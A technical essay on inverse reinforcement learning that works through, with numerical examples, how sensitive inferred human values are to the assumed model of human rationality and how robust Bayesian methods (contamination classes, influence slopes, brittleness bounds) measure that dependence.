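# How sensitive inferred human values are to the assumed model of human rationality

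## Why does inferring values from behaviour require an assumption about rationality?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone values from a record of their actions. Economists have pursued the same aim since the 1970s under the name of discrete choice modelling. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), shows that the two fields separately arrived at nearly the same equations. Besides the record, every such method needs a rule that connects a person's values to their actions. The usual rule is that people do what is best by their own values, apart from random slips. Real people depart from this rule in regular ways, and some of the resulting error can end up in the inferred values.

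A driver's trip home from work illustrates the parts of the problem. The *state* is whatever matters for the next choice, such as the junction the car has reached and the traffic ahead. The *actions* are the turns the driver can take. The *reward function* represents what the driver values by assigning a number to each step, perhaps minus one for every minute on the road and a little extra for a view of the river. The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so it describes how the driver drives but not why. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

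Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Rawat and Rust describe an IRL project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. They know of no larger published application.

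### Where the assumption enters

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". This first version made the strongest possible assumption about rationality, that the behaviour is optimal, but many rewards could still fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added heuristics to pick a fitting reward that distinguishes the observed policy as much as possible from other policies.

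Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on the single answer and asked for a probability distribution over reward functions. Bayes' theorem supplies it:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The left-hand side is the reward posterior. The last factor is the prior, the probability of each reward function before anyone has watched the person. The middle factor is the probability that a person with those values would have behaved in this way. Records of behaviour don't contain this probability, so the analyst has to supply it by specifying how values produce actions. This specification is the *demonstrator model*, also called the behavioural model or the planner in some papers. The demonstrator is the person observed.

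Ramachandran and Amir multiply the probabilities of the separate actions together, so the calculation uses the prior once but the demonstrator model once for every action. A longer record of actions therefore weakens the influence of a poor prior, as long as the prior gives the truth some probability, but it does not weaken the influence of a poor demonstrator model.

The posterior also determines what a system does on the person's behalf. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the system minimizes its expected loss by following the policy optimal for the posterior mean of the reward. If an error in the demonstrator model shifts this mean far enough, the policy will change too.

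### The three standard demonstrator models

All three rest on one quantity. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q\*(s, a), is the total discounted reward to expect from taking that action now and acting as well as possible ever after. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman optimality equation:

Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [ R + γ · max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here R is the reward for the current step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

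The **optimality** model assumes that the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q-value. It is brittle because a single mistaken action gives probability zero to every reward function under which that action is suboptimal.

**Boltzmann rationality.** The probability of an action grows exponentially with its Q-value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. If one of two turnings is worth 1 more than the other, the driver takes the better one half the time at β = 0, about 73 percent of the time at β = 1, and about 95 percent of the time at β = 3. As β grows without limit, the model approaches optimality, where the driver always takes the better turning.

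Ramachandran and Amir used this formula, and it is now used for much more than demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, applied it to corrections, to switching a robot off, and to comparisons between two outputs, where it becomes the Bradley–Terry model. They justified it by showing that if we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some fixed margin of the best reward, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds the least further structure. This makes it a reasonable default when we know nothing more, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

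In the **maximum causal entropy** model, the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. At each step the bonus is 1/β times the entropy of the action probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are). The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policy, but it uses a "soft" Q-value, in which (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q) replaces the maximum in the recursion. At β = 1, a junction with two equally good roads onward is therefore worth log 2, or about 0.69, more than a junction with one such road. If drivers drift towards junctions with many exits, a Boltzmann analysis has to attribute this to something valuable there, while in a maximum-entropy analysis the number of exits can explain it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the model as a description of limited rationality,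 using the example of a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections they could miss.

Rawat and Rust compare two interpretations of the randomness in people's choices. Bayesian IRL treats it as error, so a driver who takes the slower road one day in ten is making a mistake that day. Economists usually attribute it to tastes that the observer cannot see, so the driver had a reason that day and the slower road was the best choice. For a suitable distribution of hidden tastes, the economists' model gives the same choice probabilities as maximum causal entropy and, in a one-step choice, as Boltzmann rationality. Data on such choices therefore cannot show which interpretation is right. The difference still matters for a system that acts for the driver, because it should correct the choice of the slower road if that choice is an error and leave it alone if it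 reflects a hidden taste.

### How people depart from these models

Skalse and Abate say that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology, and that the standard formulas above are not such an account. Research on bounded rationality, meaning choice under limits of time, knowledge and computing power, has identified many things they omit. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model some of these by altering the Bellman equation one term at a time. Lowering γ, or cutting the recursion off after a few steps, gives a short-sighted person. Distorting the probabilities of the next state gives an optimist, or someone who overestimates their control over chance events. Passing R through a function that weighs losses more heavily than gains gives loss aversion. A loss-averse person may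 turn down a favourable bet, and an observer whose model omits loss aversion will tend to conclude that the prize was worth little to that person.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, provide evidence that people plan only a short way ahead, and that how far varies. They recorded 52 people crossing a simulated road and reanalysed data from 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their model kept one reward function but let the depth of planning vary with the situation. In episodes held back from training, it predicted actions with an accuracy of 0.647 on the crossing task and 0.718 on the highway task, compared with 0.549 and 0.629 for a standard method that assumes no limit on how far ahead people plan. The rewards recovered by the two methods were nonetheless consistent. A poor model of planning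 can therefore make predictions considerably less accurate while barely changing the inferred reward.

A model can also predict behaviour very well and still be wrong about values, which is the worse case for anyone who wants to know what people value. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking accurately and miss their wish to quit.

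A simple example uses two candidate reward functions for a smoker. Under the first, a cigarette brings 1 unit of pleasure and no later cost, for a total of +1. Under the second, it brings 2 units of pleasure and a later cost of 3, for a total of −1. Not smoking is worth 0 under both. The two candidates have equal prior probability, and β is 1. In one demonstrator model, the smoker foresees the later cost and does not discount it, while in the other, the smoker considers only the immediate pleasure.

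| Demonstrator model | Probability of smoking if the total is +1 | Probability of smoking if the total is −1 | Posterior after one cigarette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full foresight | 0.73 | 0.27 | 73% that smoking is worth it to the person |
| Immediate pleasure only | 0.73 | 0.88 | 55% that it is not |

The same act is evidence for opposite values under the two models, and more evidence widens the disagreement. After someone smokes a packet of twenty, with each cigarette treated as a separate choice, the first model gives odds of about 485 million to one that smoking is worth it to the person, and the second gives odds of about 42 to one that it is not.

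Evans and colleagues built a less stylised version, in which a person walks through a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. The person discounts hyperbolically, so the value of a reward at delay d is multiplied by a factor such as 1/(1 + d). Such a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Similarly, they may set out for the vegetarian cafe but go into a donut store on the way. In one set of three episodes, the person ended up at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. Inference that allowed for time inconsistency put probability 0.59 on a preference for the cafe. Inference without it favoured donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Three episodes provide only weak support for a cafe preference, but allowing for time inconsistency was enough to reverse the inferred preference.

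False beliefs also make it harder to infer values from behaviour. In a different episode, the person takes a long way round, and a noodle shop on the map is closed. The person may have taken the detour to avoid the donuts, or may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop had shut. In the second case, the route is evidence that the person likes the noodle shop, even though they never ate there.

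Ramachandran and Amir also assumed that the policy stays fixed while the analyst watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on imperfect humans, including that of Evans and colleagues, keeps this assumption. Someone new to a city who is still trying out restaurants violates it without being biased.

Inferred values are hard to check against real people's true values. As Chan and colleagues observe, an experimenter who asks people for their true reward functions has to interpret the answers, which itself requires assumptions about how people are biased. They therefore simulated their demonstrators so that they could set the true reward.

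### Wrong model or several right answers

Misspecification is a difference between the assumed demonstrator model and the process that produced the behaviour. Skalse and Abate distinguish it from *partial identifiability*, which remains even when the model is exactly right, because several reward functions lead to the same behaviour and no amount of data is enough to tell which is correct. In an example from Ramachandran and Amir, a demonstrator keeps returning to a state where the best action leads at random either back to that state or to one of two others. A high reward in any one of the three states would explain this behaviour.

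Some of this ambiguity can be stated precisely. If h is any function that assigns a number to each state, adding γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ does not change behaviour. The additions cancel along any path, apart from an amount fixed by the starting point, so every policy's total changes by the same amount. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Under maximum causal entropy with β = 1, this reward fits the behaviour perfectly but only restates it.

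Skalse and Abate show that, under each of the standard models, the ambiguity causes no trouble when the system uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it, but that there is no such guarantee in a new environment. For example, if the city closes a bridge, two rewards that explained the old commute equally well may recommend different detours. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that observing maximum-entropy demonstrators with the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity.

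In a Bayesian analysis, ambiguity appears as spread in the posterior, because rewards that explain the behaviour equally well keep the relative odds that the prior gave them. Misspecification may not widen the posterior at all. As the example of the packet of cigarettes showed, the posterior can narrow with every observation and settle on the wrong reward. Inferring the demonstrator model from the same behaviour as the reward is not enough to solve this, since many pairs of model and reward fit equally well, and an impossibility result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann shows that a preference for simple explanations does not pick out the right pair.

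### Ten choices between a and b

The dependence on the demonstrator model is easy to calculate in a much smaller case. A person chooses between options a and b ten times, and picks option a seven times. Under hypothesis A, option a is worth 1 more to the person than option b, and under hypothesis B it is worth 1 less. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of one half. Only the difference in worth matters, because adding the same amount to both options would not change any choice.

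Each choice yields only the thing chosen and has no later consequences, so its Q-value equals its reward and the discount factor has no effect. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are therefore equivalent here. Optimality cannot explain the record, because it gives the record probability zero under A, where the three choices of b would be impossible, and under B, where the seven choices of a would be.

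Write p for the probability that the person takes a on any one occasion if A is true, and q for the same probability if B is true. With the choices independent and the prior even, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of A against B = p⁷(1 − p)³ / q⁷(1 − q)³

If a system must then choose for the person and maximises expected reward, it picks a when these odds exceed one and b when they are below one. The exponents are determined by the record, while the values of p and q come from the demonstrator model.

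## How can dependence on an assumption be measured?

Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, a person who values a more chooses it with probability 0.731, and a person who values b more chooses a with probability 0.269. Seven choices of a and three of b then give odds of e⁴, about 55 to 1, in favour of hypothesis A, so its posterior probability P(A) is 0.982. Robust Bayesian analysis is a branch of statistics that measures how much a result like P(A) changes when an assumption behind it, here the demonstrator model, changes.

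### Ranges and slopes

The idea of varying an assumption to see how a conclusion changes predates the computers that made it practical. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) quotes the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, who held that any initial opinion is "only vaguely acceptable" and that one should also find out what happens when it changes within a reasonable neighbourhood. Statisticians have two ways of doing this. A global analysis defines a class of alternative assumptions and computes the lowest and highest values the conclusion takes across that class. A local analysis computes the rate at which the conclusion changes when the assumption changes by a very small amount.

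The best-known class for the global analysis is the ε-contamination class, which Watson and Holmes trace to a 1986 paper by Berger and Berliner. It contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε) · π₀ + ε · q

where π₀ is the prior that the analyst wrote down and q is a contaminating distribution from some stated set. With ε = 0.1, the analyst stands by nine tenths of the original prior and leaves open what the remaining tenth looks like. The stated set matters a great deal. According to Watson and Holmes, statisticians usually keep it from getting too big, for instance by admitting only distributions with a single peak. The local analysis of the same class owes most to Paul Gustafson, who in 1996 worked out how fast a posterior average changes as a small amount of q enters the prior.

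Both kinds of analysis apply to a particular conclusion, and an error that is harmless for one conclusion can be serious for another. Watson and Holmes describe a statistician who fits a normal distribution to data from an exponential one. With a large sample, this error barely affects the estimated mean, but the estimated probability that a value falls in a given interval may be far off. For a system that acts on inferred values, the relevant conclusion is often just which option the person values more.

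Most of this work concerns the prior. Di Noia, Ruggeri and Mira (2026), in *Likelihood distortion and Bayesian local robustness*, note that the likelihood has received much less attention, partly because the mathematics is harder and partly because many statisticians regard the likelihood as more objective than the prior. The second reason does not apply to reward inference, where the likelihood is the demonstrator model and decades of psychology give grounds to doubt that model.

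### Putting the demonstrator model into the prior

The methods for priors also cover the demonstrator model if the analyst writes down a prior over pairs, each consisting of a reward function and a rule that turns it into behaviour. The standard analysis is the special case in which every pair with nonzero probability has the same rule, such as Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. Contaminating this prior means giving a share ε of the probability to pairs with other rules. Each pair specifies how probable each action is, which fixes the likelihood of the record under that pair. The only uncertainty is about which pair is true, so the formulas for contaminated priors apply without modification.

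*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) already uses a joint prior of this form. It has a prior over reward functions and, for each reward function, a probability distribution over the policies the person might follow. Wei, Zeng and colleagues take a partly similar approach in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They estimate an expert's reward function together with the expert's beliefs about how the environment works, using a prior on how accurate those beliefs are. In simulated robot-control tasks, their learned policy was robust under a prior that the expert's beliefs were highly accurate. However, this result concerns the policy's performance, and they do not compute a range for the posterior.

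No published study appears to have placed an ε-contamination class around a reward posterior. The numbers below come from applying the general formulas to the ten choices between a and b, not from a reported experiment.

Changing the likelihood also changes what the prior means, which Watson and Holmes call a thorny issue. In an example from Di Noia and colleagues, a modified likelihood turns a process with rate θ into one with rate αθ, so a prior on θ is no longer a prior on the rate at which events happen. Boltzmann rationality has the same feature, since β and the reward differences enter the formula only as a product. A person with β = 2 for whom a is worth half a unit more than b behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 for whom it is worth one unit more. The size of the difference therefore has no fixed meaning across demonstrator models, but which option is worth more does, and the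 system's choice between a and b depends only on that here. P(A) below is therefore the probability that the person values a more.

### How far the posterior can fall

Let C be any set of pairs, such as all the pairs in which the person values a more. Let P(C) be its posterior probability under the original prior, and let m be the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the record averaged over that prior. After contamination, the original prior contributes a weight of (1 − ε)·m·P(C) to C and (1 − ε)·m·(1 − P(C)) to the rest. The contaminating distribution adds ε times its own average likelihood, divided between C and the rest according to where its pairs lie.

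To push the posterior probability of C as low as possible, all of the contaminating probability has to go outside C, because any that goes inside would help C. Outside C, it does the most damage on the one pair that makes the record most likely. If L is the likelihood of the record under that pair, then

lowest P(C) = (1 − ε) · m · P(C) / [ (1 − ε) · m + ε · L ]

Al-Labadi and Evans prove this formula in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) and credit it to the statistician Peter Huber, who published it in 1973. The same argument gives the highest value when the contaminating probability is placed inside C.

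For the ten choices at β = 1, the probability of the exact sequence is 0.00217 under A and 0.00004 under B, so m is 0.001105. Now suppose that the analyst may have overlooked people who take a with some fixed probability whatever they value. Perhaps a is at the top of the menu, or they have always ordered it. Among such people who in fact value b more, those who take a seven times in ten make the record most likely, with L = 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ = 0.00222. At ε = 0.1 this gives

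lowest P(A) = 0.9 × 0.001105 × 0.982 / (0.9 × 0.001105 + 0.1 × 0.00222) ≈ 0.80

If the overlooked people value a more, P(A) rises to at most 0.985, so the full range is 0.80 to 0.985. With 10% doubt about the demonstrator model, P(A) can therefore fall by about 0.18 from the original 0.982 but rise by at most 0.003.

If q can be anything, however, P(A) can fall to about 0.01. The worst contaminant is then a person who values b more and was certain to produce this exact sequence of seven a's and three b's, so that L = 1. The table gives the lowest P(A) at ε = 0.1 for four sets of contaminants, for a record ten times as long, and for an analyst who started from β = 3.

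| Contaminants allowed | β = 1, 7 of 10 choices for a | β = 1, 70 of 100 | β = 3, 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| Boltzmann-rational people with any β | 0.89 | 0.9999 | 0.26 |
| People who take a with a fixed probability | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Anyone | 0.01 | practically 0 | 0.0003 |

We can learn little about the ten choices from the bottom row. For any record, we can imagine a person who was bound to produce it, so an analysis that allows such people will always find that behaviour is nearly worthless as evidence. The row for fixed probabilities is more useful because people commonly choose by habit, by an option's position or by default, and the people in that row do not need to have known the record in advance.

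Another way to use the formula is to solve it for ε and find the share of contamination at which P(A) could drop to one half, where a system that maximises expected reward would become indifferent between a and b. With fixed-probability contaminants and β = 1, that share is 32 percent. An analyst who thinks it very unlikely that a third of the prior belongs to people like that can let the system choose a. With β = 3 the share is only 1.7 percent. (A more cautious system could choose whatever does best under the worst prior in the class, a rule called Γ-minimax.)

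The conclusion is easier to overturn under β = 3 than under β = 1, even though the analyst who assumes β = 3 starts out more confident. A person with β = 3 who values a more takes b only about one time in twenty, but this record has three b's in ten choices. The assumed model therefore gives the record a very low probability even under its best-fitting hypothesis. Almost any alternative that predicts a fair number of b's fits better, including a person who values b more but chooses by coin flip. This is why even the Boltzmann-rational contaminants can bring P(A) down to 0.26.

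Al-Labadi and Evans showed a general pattern of this kind for priors. The inferences they study are robust when the data do not conflict with the prior, but may not be when the true value lies in the prior's tails. In their version of Huber's formula, sensitivity to the prior depends on L/m, the factor by which the best contaminant predicts the data better than the original prior. In the example, this ratio is 2.0 at β = 1 and 59 at β = 3. An analyst can compute it before trying anything more elaborate, and a large value suggests that the posterior's confidence comes from the model rather than from a good fit.

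### Why a longer record may not help

With 70 choices of a in 100, the ordinary posterior at β = 1 differs from certainty by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, but the lower bound with fixed-probability contaminants falls from 0.80 to 0.78. With 700 choices of a in 1,000, the lower bound falls to 0.29.

Suppose the person had chosen a exactly 73.1 percent of the time, as the model predicts for someone who values a more. Any record of choices would then be equally likely to come from that person or from someone who values b more but takes a 73.1 percent of the time out of habit, so no number of observations could tell them apart. Additional choices would rule out only the people with β = 1 who value b more. The contaminated prior gives a probability of 0.45 to the person who values a more and up to 0.10 to the one who acts from habit, so the lower bound would settle at 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

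The actual frequency is 70 percent, though, and the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts a slightly different one. Each further choice slightly favours a contaminant that predicts the correct frequency, and over a thousand choices these advantages multiply to a factor of 11. In general, when a model leaves out the truth, the posterior converges under suitable regularity conditions on whichever available hypothesis best predicts the data, even if that hypothesis is wrong about the quantity the analyst wants to know (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013, *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*).

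The second row of the table shows the opposite. If the only overlooked people are Boltzmann-rational with an unknown β, then anyone who values b more takes a at most half the time. Seventy choices of a in a hundred are strong evidence against all of them, and at β = 1 the lower bound rises to 0.9999. So more data can remove the dependence on how *noisy* the person is, provided that the assumed model fits reasonably well, but not the dependence on whether the person has a systematic bias towards a.

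The fixed-probability contaminant in these calculations is arguably too convenient, because its probability of taking a, 0.7, was chosen to match the 70 percent of a's in the record. A fairer version spreads the contaminating probability evenly over all fixed probabilities from 0 to 1, before anyone sees the data, while still supposing that these people value b more. P(A) is then 0.91 after ten choices and 0.97 after a hundred, so a good part of the worst-case drop in P(A) came from fitting the contaminant to the data. But after 10,000 choices at the same frequency, P(A) is practically zero. By then the record is clearly inconsistent with the β = 1 model, so nearly all the probability is on the contaminants, which assume that the person values b more. If half of them valued a and half valued b, P(A) would end up at one half, its value before any choices were observed.

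### Contaminating single actions

In 1964, Huber introduced another statistical model of contamination, which can look similar when written down. *Bayesian Robustness* (2019) uses it in a Bayesian setting. Each data point comes from the assumed distribution with high probability, and otherwise from an arbitrary distribution. The aim is to recover the posterior that the uncorrupted points alone would have given. Applied to a demonstrator, this means that the person usually follows the assumed model but sometimes does something else, such as misreading the menu, pressing the wrong button, or letting a friend order.

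Suppose that some other rule decides one choice in ten, on average. If that rule is a coin flip, P(A) falls from 0.982 to 0.972. More generally, the rule could be any fixed tendency towards a or b, and could differ between the two hypotheses. A person who values a more would then choose a with a probability between 0.658 and 0.758, and a person who values b more would choose a with a probability between 0.242 and 0.342. P(A) is lowest, at 0.93, when these probabilities are 0.758 and 0.342. With a hundred choices, even the lowest P(A) is indistinguishable from 1. The other rule would have to decide nearly a third of all choices before the two kinds of people could choose a equally often.

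These results are far more reassuring than those for contaminated pairs, although a tenth was in doubt in both cases. With contaminated actions, the analyst is sure that the demonstrator model holds for nine actions in ten, and the slips leave the pattern of the other choices intact. With contaminated pairs, the analyst is 90 percent sure of the model, but it may be wrong about every choice the person makes. Methods that clean up single actions therefore suit lapses of attention, but they have no clean choices to find when a smoker cannot look ahead or a diner always takes the top item.

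### Slopes: small contaminations

The local measure comes from the same mixture. Al-Labadi and Evans write the posterior from a contaminated prior as a weighted average of the original posterior and the posterior that q would have given alone. The weight on q's posterior is

w = ε · m_q / [ (1 − ε) · m + ε · m_q ]

where m_q is the average likelihood of the record under q. When ε is very small, w is approximately ε·m_q/m. The rate at which any posterior mean changes as contamination begins is therefore

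slope = (m_q / m) × (posterior mean under q − original posterior mean)

A contaminant has a large effect only if it both predicts the record well compared with the original prior and leads to a different conclusion. The analyst can evaluate the formula for one suspected bias at a time, without searching over a class.

For a person who values b more and takes a seven times in ten, m_q/m is 2.01 and the posterior probability of A under q is zero. The slope of P(A) is 2.01 × (0 − 0.982), or about −1.98, so one percent of such contamination lowers P(A) by about two percentage points. For a person who values b more but chooses by coin flip, the slope is −0.87. For a person who values a more and takes it seven times in ten, the slope is +0.04, because that person fits the data well but agrees with what the analyst already believed. For the imaginary person who was certain to produce this exact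 sequence, the slope is −888.

A list like this is a small version of what Gustafson called the influence function, which gives the effect of adding a little probability at each point in the space of hypotheses. *The Prior Influence Function in Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2016) shows how to calculate it efficiently for large approximate models. An analyst can use the function to find which kinds of demonstrator would distort the results most if left out by mistake, and a psychologist could then say whether such people exist.

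The slope is a reliable guide only when ε is near zero. At β = 1 and ε = 0.1, a line with slope −1.98 predicts that P(A) will fall to 0.78, and the exact value is 0.80. At β = 3 with the same ε, the slope is about −59, so the line predicts a probability of −4.9, while the exact value is 0.13. Giordano and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation modelled on microcredit trials, with 3,000 observations over 30 sites and true values set far from the prior. The posterior mean changed steeply at first but levelled off when ε was only slightly above zero, so extrapolating the initial slope greatly overstated the effect of swapping one prior for the other. They show that the slope equals the effect of a complete swap multiplied by m_q/m, so the two agree only if both priors predict the data about equally well.

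A local analysis can also understate how much an estimate depends on the prior. In *Local and global robustness in conjugate Bayesian analysis*, Maroufy and Marriott (2015) drew 15 observations from a normal distribution with mean 1 and used a normal prior centred on 2. They then looked for the most harmful prior in a class that kept the same mean and differed mainly in its tails. That prior moved the estimate by about 1.2 posterior standard deviations. When they instead used a local analysis, following the direction with the steepest initial slope to the edge of the class, the estimate moved by 0.56, less than half as far.

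### The slope in β

An analyst who trusts the Boltzmann form may still be unsure of the rationality coefficient, and the effect of a small change in β also has a compact formula. The logarithm of the Boltzmann probability of an action is β·Q\*(s, a) minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Its derivative with respect to β is the Q-value of the action taken minus the average Q-value that the model expects the person to obtain in that state. Adding these differences over the record gives a score for each reward function:

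S = Σ [ Q\*(s, a) − average of Q\*(s, a′) under the Boltzmann policy ]

The score is positive if the person chose better, by the standards of that reward function, than the model predicts, and negative if they chose worse. A slight increase in β raises the weight of each reward function in proportion to its score. Because the weights must still sum to one, what counts is a score's distance from the posterior average. For any quantity g that depends on the reward function, this gives

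d/dβ of the posterior mean of g = posterior covariance of g and S

Di Noia and colleagues prove a result of the same form for a wide family of changes to the likelihood. They point out that the result is practical because the covariance uses only the original posterior. Someone who has already drawn samples from the reward posterior can compute the sensitivity from them without running the inference again. Under maximum causal entropy, the score has an extra term because the soft Q-values themselves depend on β.

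In the example, the better option counts as 1 and the other as 0. Under A, the person collected 7 in ten choices and the expected total was 7.31, so S = −0.31. Under B, they collected 3 and the expected total was again 7.31, so S = −4.31. The covariance of S with the indicator of A is 0.982 × 0.018 × 4, or about 0.07. Increasing β from 1 to 1.1 therefore raises P(A) by a little less than 0.007.

At β = 3 the same calculation gives 0.000025. This small derivative does not show that the conclusion is stable, because a tenth of contamination can bring P(A) down to 0.13 at the same β. The derivative measures the effect of replacing one Boltzmann model with another nearby, and the models near β = 3 all imply that the person values a more, though they all fit the record badly. An analyst who varies β and sees no change has tested only for an error in the value of β, not for a bias towards a.

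### Brittleness and stability

All the calculations so far used a sizeable error, such as a tenth, but even a tiny error in the demonstrator model could lead to a large error in the posterior. Owhadi and colleagues proved that, in many problems, two people can use models that are arbitrarily close together, see the same data, and reach opposite conclusions. They call this extreme sensitivity brittleness.

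Their companion paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013), gives a simple example in which the aim is to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. The model has one parameter, θ. The distribution is concentrated near 1 when θ is near 1, and near 0 when θ is near 0. With a uniform prior on θ and a single observation of 0.5, the estimate of the mean is one half.

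We can now alter the model so that, for every θ below 0.999, the probability of landing in a very narrow gap around 0.5 is multiplied by a billionth. The gap can be so narrow that the altered distributions are almost identical to the originals, with no event's probability changing by more than a minute amount. But the one observation fell into the gap. Only values of θ above 0.999 still explain it well, so the mean is close to 1. The reverse change gives an estimate close to 0. Both changes require a measurement precise enough to place the observation inside the gap.

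Owhadi and colleagues anticipate the objection that nobody would propose a model with a hole exactly where the data turned out to be. They argue that the worst prior in a robust Bayesian analysis always depends on the data, so anyone who rejects their example for that reason must reject the whole method. They also see no way to say that a prior depends on the data "too much" without arguing in a circle. This is a fair point about worst cases, but an analyst can instead state the plausible biases before looking at the record. The evenly spread contaminants above were of this kind. After ten choices, they did less damage than the tuned ones, but still some.

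Their second argument is harder to answer. If the data were equally likely under every hypothesis, the posterior would equal the prior. No small change to the model could then make much difference, but we would also learn nothing from the data. Learning requires that some hypotheses make the data much more probable than others do, and errors in those probabilities can then distort the posterior.

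Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proved what looks like the opposite. If likelihoods are scaled so that none exceeds 1, and Z is their average under the prior, then

change in the posterior ≤ (2 / Z) × change in the prior

where both changes are in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. A similar inequality holds for changes in the likelihood. For the ten choices at β = 1 with fixed-probability contaminants, Z is 0.497, and a contamination of 0.1 can move P(A) by at most 0.40. This guarantees that P(A) stays above 0.58. Huber's exact formula gave 0.80, so the guarantee is valid but loose. At β = 3, Z is 0.017, and the inequality permits a change of more than 1, which is no guarantee at all.

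Sprungk points out that as data accumulate, fewer hypotheses fit them well, so Z shrinks and the posterior becomes *more* sensitive to the prior and the likelihood. This is compatible with the classical theorem that, under suitable conditions, the posterior closes in on the truth, because the theorem holds only for priors that give some probability to the neighbourhood of the truth. A very small change to a prior can remove that probability. In reward inference, it is normally missing from the start, because the standard prior gives no probability to the true pair of reward function and behaviour if the person has a bias that the demonstrator model omits.

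Brittleness and stability are compatible because the two theorems measure the size of an error differently. Owhadi and colleagues call two models close if, for every hypothesis, they give nearly the same probabilities to all the data that *might* have been observed. Sprungk compares the log-likelihoods that the two models assign to the data actually observed, averaged over the hypotheses. The gap around 0.5 can be made an arbitrarily small error by Owhadi and colleagues' measure, but it is very large by Sprungk's, because the log-likelihood of the actual observation changes by about 21 for 99.9 percent of the values of θ. Sprungk's inequality therefore allows the large change in the posterior that occurs here.

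Owhadi and colleagues prove another brittleness result for priors that an analyst has specified only in part, for example by fixing only the distribution of the first thousand moments. With sufficiently precise data, the estimate of a mean between 0 and 1 can then fall anywhere in that range. Sprungk again explains that the class of priors fitting the specification is, in general, quite different from a small neighbourhood of one prior. Two priors can agree on everything the analyst specified and still be far apart.

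Owhadi and colleagues note that Bayesian inference is robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes. A single choice between a and b has two, so inference from such choices is robust, at least formally. This agrees with the results for contaminated actions, where changing the probabilities of each choice by up to a tenth left P(A) at 0.93 or more. A driver's steering angles and the path of a hand are continuous, so the brittleness theorem is directly relevant to fine measurements of them.

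Even for plain choices, whether a small error in the demonstrator model is safe depends on how the error is measured. The record of ten choices is one of 1,024 possible sequences, and its probability was only 0.00217 under A, the better hypothesis. Moving about 0.1 percent of the total probability onto this sequence under B, and the same amount away from it under A, would make the record equally likely under both. For the record of a hundred choices, a shift of about 10⁻²⁷ would be enough. A claim that a demonstrator model predicts people's behaviour over a long period "to within one percent" would therefore give no protection if the one percent were total variation over whole records.

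A bound on the ratio between the true and modelled probabilities does protect the conclusion. Suppose that, under each hypothesis, the true probability of every choice is within a factor k of the probability that the demonstrator model assigns. The model's error then distorts the odds by a factor of at most k² per choice. At β = 1, with seven choices in ten for a, the odds in favour of A grow on average by a factor of e^0.4 per choice. A therefore remains the more probable hypothesis, however long the record is, as long as k is below e^0.2, or about 1.22. A person who values b more but takes a seven times in ten breaks this condition, since the model puts their probability of taking a at 0.269 and the true figure is 2.6 times as high.

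## Does it matter how noisy the human is assumed to be?

An analyst who assumes the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational person has the right form of model but the wrong amount of noise. This mistake is easy to make. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, point out that earlier work often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or chose one value by rule of thumb for every kind of feedback. A theorem from 2023 implies that such an error can be harmless, while experiments from 2022 and 2026 found that it can do a lot of damage. These findings are compatible because the experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions.

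### The size of a reward and the noise in a choice

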